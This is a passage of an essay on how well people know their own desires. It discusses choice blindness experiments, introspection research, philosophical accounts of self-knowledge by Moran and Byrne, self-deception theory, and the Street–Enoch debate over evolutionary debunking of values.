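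Nisbett and Wilson acknowledge that the shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking silly. They also accept that people may often be right to name another cause as more important. This second point hardly applies to the shoppers, because the quality of the nylon can't explain a preference for one of four identical pairs.

*Telling Just What We Know* (2025) objects that sceptics have confused a decision with its causes. A shopper might be well aware of comparing the stockings and settling on one pair, even if she doesn't know what swayed her. The paper defends her awareness of making the decision but concedes that she may not know why she prefers that pair.

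People describe how they choose more accurately when the options differ in several ways. *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* compared the importance people said they had given to each feature with the weights that best fitted their choices. The average correlation ranged from 0.57 to 0.86 across the studies, where 1 is perfect agreement. Between a third and a half of the participants also correctly identified their whole method of choosing, two to three times as many as would do so by chance. In earlier studies, stockbrokers and clinical psychologists were also partly right about how they weighed evidence, but Nisbett and Wilson thought they might just be repeating rules they had learned. To rule this out, researchers have to check whether people's reports predict their own choices better than other people's guesses do.

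### Noticing without saying so

*Choice blindness in financial decision making* lists later experiments that found choice blindness about consumer goods, moral attitudes, political preferences and people's reports of their own psychiatric symptoms. *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm* describes a computer version of the face experiment in Singapore, in which people noticed 16.9 per cent of the switches at the time.

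But people may notice a switch and say nothing. Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, tested this with 64 people who chose between pictures on a screen. The computer switched eight of each person's choices and displayed the wrong picture for five seconds before the person was asked to explain the choice. In the first experiment, 41 people chose between colour photographs and mentioned 56 per cent of the switches at the time. Afterwards, they correctly identified 115 of the 138 switches they had not mentioned. Of the ten people who had never mentioned a switch, nine said they had thought the switches were part of the experiment, and eight said they had given reasons for the wrong picture anyway. So a fluent explanation of a choice someone didn't make doesn't show that they have forgotten what they chose.

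In the second experiment, 23 people chose between black-and-white faces, and they later identified only 20 of the 68 switches they had not mentioned at the time. Grassi and colleagues think unfamiliar faces are hard to remember, which may have exaggerated choice blindness in the original study. People's pupils also widened more after a switch, whether or not they mentioned it, which the researchers take as a sign of surprise. But in the experiment with faces, the pupils also widened after switches that people neither mentioned nor later identified. Pupils may therefore react to switches that people are unaware of.

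Grassi and colleagues accept that their results may not fully apply to card tricks, where participants cannot blame a wrong photograph on pressing the wrong key. Johansson and colleagues told participants about the switches afterwards and asked whether they had noticed any. They accepted a "no" without checking, and only the other participants looked through the photographs to pick out switches. In *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children*, adolescents noticed about 10 per cent of switches at the time and 55 to 58 per cent afterwards. Participants who noticed a switch but said nothing probably account for some of the original effect, but nobody knows how much.

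Forgetting doesn't fully explain choice blindness either. Sagana, Sauerland and Merckelbach (2014), in *Memory impairment is not sufficient for choice blindness to occur*, asked 88 people to rate faces out of ten, and later showed them three of their ratings altered by three points. People failed to notice the change on nearly 41 per cent of these trials. But when they learned that some ratings were false and tried to recall their own, they gave the false rating on only 3 per cent.

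Careful questioning helps too. In *A gap in Nisbett and Wilson's findings*, Petitmengin, Remillieux and colleagues (2013) repeated the face experiment but had an expert guide people through describing some of their choices. With this help, people detected 80 per cent of the switches. Petitmengin and colleagues conclude that people are usually unaware of how they decide but can become aware. Describing a choice in detail may instead help people remember the face.

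### Wrong about the reason, right about the choice

The shopper who was wrong about why she preferred the stockings on the right still knew which pair she preferred. Nisbett and Wilson agree that people know their own sensations, and know their emotions, evaluations and plans better than observers do. They argue that people lack access to the processes that produce these states.

Bortolotti and Sullivan-Bissett (2021) distinguish two interpretations of the face experiment. In a choice error, the participant is wrong about which face is her choice, so she doesn't know what she prefers. In a choice change, seeing the second face as her choice has made it her choice, and she is wrong only in thinking that it always was. They favour the second. If they are right, a participant who praises the dark-haired woman knows what she prefers now, but doesn't know that she preferred someone else a few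 seconds ago.

The Singapore experiment gives this interpretation some support. After people explained a choice of face, they preferred that face more, even when the choice had not been theirs. The change lasted for minutes but not for days or weeks.

Judging which of two strangers is more attractive is also a poor example of wanting something, because the choice has no consequences for the person judging. Grassi and colleagues cite an experiment in which children chose between familiar brands of chocolate and noticed about 85 per cent of the switches. A thirsty man who asked for water and was given salt would be even less likely to miss the switch and explain why he had chosen salt.

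### Looking at the peach

People may learn what they want without observing how their minds produce choices. The philosopher Gareth Evans noticed that when someone asks whether you believe there will be a third world war, you think about world politics, not about your own mind. Richard Moran, in *Authority and Estrangement* (2001), applied a similar idea to other attitudes, including some desires. On his view, a woman who wonders whether she wants to change jobs can answer by considering whether the new job is worth wanting, and in this way she makes up her mind rather than discovering a desire she already had.

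Alex Byrne treats the same move as an inference. Roughly, his rule is that if doing something is a desirable option, you should believe that you want to do it. For example, a woman wondering whether she wants a peach sees that it is ripe and concludes that she does. A peach can be ripe without her wanting it, but Byrne defends the inference on the grounds that people usually want what they consider desirable, so anyone who follows the rule will usually be right.

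The rule might explain some of what happened in the face experiment. A participant who looks at the photograph in her hand and finds the dark hair attractive has learned something true about her present tastes. But she can't find out this way which face she preferred before the switch.

Lauren Ashwell argued in 2013 that what people want can differ from what they judge desirable in ways that Byrne's account can't explain. A man lying on a sofa may sincerely judge that a swim would be pleasant and good for him but feel no desire to swim. If he followed Byrne's rule and inferred his desire from that judgment, he would wrongly conclude that he wants to swim. Conversely, a woman in a rage may want to smash a plate but see nothing good about doing so. She knows that she wants to, but she can't have learned this by judging it desirable.

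Byrne allows the rule to have exceptions. If the man knows that he intends to stay on the sofa, even though he doesn't think staying is better, he has evidence that he lacks the usual desire to swim. This helps only if he has already decided to stay. In the other case, Byrne could say that smashing the plate seems desirable in one respect, because it would be satisfying. But it would be satisfying only because she wants to do it, so she would have to know about her desire before she could apply the rule.

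Moran avoids the second problem by limiting his account to desires that depend on reasons. He doesn't expect someone to find out whether she is hungry by considering whether food is worth wanting. This restriction is plausible, but it excludes many of the desires that evolution is supposed to explain. In Hume's chain, a man could discover whether he wants to exercise by reflecting on his health, but he has no further reason for hating pain to reflect on, and knows that he hates it because it hurts.

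### Why people might not know

Perhaps people's knowledge of their desires is limited because their ancestors didn't need more. An animal has to act on its needs, but it doesn't have to describe them. Bodily signals can send a thirsty animal to a pond without giving it any information it could report. Even if the animal could talk, an accurate account of why it preferred the pond to berries might have little use.

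This explains why people lack information about their desires, but not why they confidently give wrong answers. Nisbett and Wilson add that people rarely find out when their explanations are wrong. An insomniac who blames stress can always find something stressful in his life, and if he sleeps well in the most stressful week of the year, he can say that the stress exhausted him.

In *The Evolution and Psychology of Self-Deception* (2011), William von Hippel and Robert Trivers argued that some of this ignorance is useful, because people deceive themselves in order to deceive others better. A liar may look nervous, and he has to keep track of both the truth and his story. Someone who believes the story avoids these problems, and others may punish him less if they discover it is false, since he seems to have made an honest mistake. For example, a man who wants to run a charity for the status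 may be more convincing if he thinks he only wants to help.

If von Hippel and Trivers are right about why people misunderstand their desires, these mistakes should tend to make people look good, especially when others would act differently if they knew the truth. The face experiment doesn't fit this pattern, because nobody gains an obvious advantage by claiming to prefer dark hair. Their theory can therefore at most explain other mistakes.

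The commentary *Choice blindness and the non-unitary nature of the human mind* (2011) says that choice blindness supports its picture of a divided mind but also creates a problem for it. Someone who tricks himself into believing he has a preference may end up having it. If the man with the charity comes to want to help, he is no longer deceiving anyone, and he may turn down a prominent job because a dull one would help more people. He would then lose the status that self-deception was supposed to win him. Self-deception would work better if the false belief affected what he said but not what he did.

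### Values that people partly make

These explanations assume that a person has a definite desire and fails to see it. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen gives a reason to doubt this in *Ah Motiva 2*, an essay on improving the concept of values. He argues that a human value isn't a single item in the mind. A friendship, for instance, is made up partly of memories, activities that are better with the friend there, and habits of attention, such as noticing the friend across a street. It is hard to see how the friendship could remain if someone lost all of these. So a man who looked inside himself for a single state of caring about his friend would not find one.

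Benson-Tilsen also suggests that people make new values by interpreting the traits they already have. Under a rule he calls FIAT, a person treats a trait as an imperfect expression of what a stronger, imaginary mind is striving for, and then adopts that mind's larger aim. In a related example, a woman who can sing concludes that God gave her a voice so that she could sing. She had used her voice mainly for speaking, and now singing is one of its purposes too. Benson-Tilsen thinks this way of interpreting oneself mostly makes sense, though he doesn't think that God literally gave people their traits for a purpose.

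Suppose a man often stops to help lost tourists, enjoys explaining things and gets annoyed by bad textbooks. He decides that these are signs that he wants to teach. On an ordinary view of self-knowledge, he has discovered a desire that had influenced him for years. On Benson-Tilsen's view, he may have had only separate habits and feelings, and the desire to teach may begin when he interprets them this way. If so, he had no finished desire to be right or wrong about before then.

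This fits Moran's claim that people sometimes answer a question about what they want by making up their minds. It also raises the same difficulty as inferring desires from behaviour, because the same traits fit many aims. The man could as easily decide that he is meant to run a travel agency, or that he enjoys feeling superior. If nothing in him makes one interpretation better than another, his choice of aim is arbitrary. If something in him does, for example that he would be miserable selling holidays, he already had desires or dislikes that he could be wrong about.

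The suggestion is more plausible for careers, friendships and ideals than for thirst, since a rat can want salt without interpreting itself. It also doesn't explain how wanting begins, because a person who looks for a coherent aim in his habits must already care about having one. Benson-Tilsen offers examples rather than experiments, and in Singapore, the preferences that people acquired from explaining a choice faded quickly. A man who spends years training as a teacher gives his new aim much more support than explaining a choice does, but his case doesn't test the theory.

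### What an origin can tell the owner

A woman may learn that a taste for sugar spread because it helped her ancestors reproduce. She can then expect to want more sugar than is good for her in a city full of cheap sweets, and keep the biscuits out of sight. But she hasn't learned why she ate a slice of cake this afternoon. She may have eaten it to please her host. If she explains every slice by evolution, she is applying a general theory to herself, as Nisbett and Wilson's readers did when they explained why a story moved them.

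She might also wonder whether the origin of her desires should change what she values. In *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* (2006), Sharon Street argues that evolution undermines belief in mind-independent values, those that hold whatever anyone thinks or wants. Street starts from the claim that natural selection strongly influenced what people value, such as the survival of their children. Anyone who believes in mind-independent values must then explain how selection was related to them.

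If selection shaped people's values without regard to which were correct, it would be an extraordinary coincidence for people to have ended up with mostly correct ones. The alternative is that selection favoured people who recognised the correct values. Street thinks this is a poor scientific explanation because a simpler one is available. Parents who value their children feed them, and children who eat survive, whether or not children have any value apart from what people care about. Street therefore rejects mind-independent values and holds that value depends on what creatures value.

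David Enoch replied in 2010 that selection and value could be related even if no one's ancestors had detected value. Selection tends to make people value whatever helps them survive, so if survival is at least somewhat good, selection also tends to make them value things that are good. Their values would then be roughly correct, and this would be no more of a coincidence than two clocks agreeing because they were set by the same signal.

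Street answers that such replies assume what is in question, since selection would have led people to think survival good whether or not it was. Enoch can respond that we can't defend any of our faculties without trusting some of the beliefs they give us. To show that eyesight is reliable, for example, we have to rely on things we have seen. But eyesight evolved partly because it helped animals see cliffs and predators, whereas the evolutionary explanation of parental love doesn't involve the value of children. Enoch shows that belief in mind-independent values can be consistent, but he gives doubters little reason to adopt it.

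Street's argument concerns a belief about values and doesn't imply that a mother should stop wanting her children to live. The origin of a belief can discredit it. If a man learns that he believes his neighbour is a thief only because a hypnotist told him so, he should stop trusting the belief, since he would hold it whether or not it was true. A desire for a peach, or for a child's safety, isn't true or false, so its origin can't discredit it in the same way. But a desire may depend on a belief. If the man wants revenge only because he takes his anger as proof that his neighbour has wronged him, learning that selection made people quick to anger could weaken both that belief and his desire.

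A desire's origin can't justify it either. Selection favoured whatever left more descendants, which may have included jealousy and vengefulness as well as parental love. If being a product of selection made a desire good or bad, all three would be good or all three would be bad. A father who wants to keep his love for his daughter and get rid of his jealousy needs some other reason to treat them differently. For example, his jealousy may be making his wife miserable, and he cares about her happiness.
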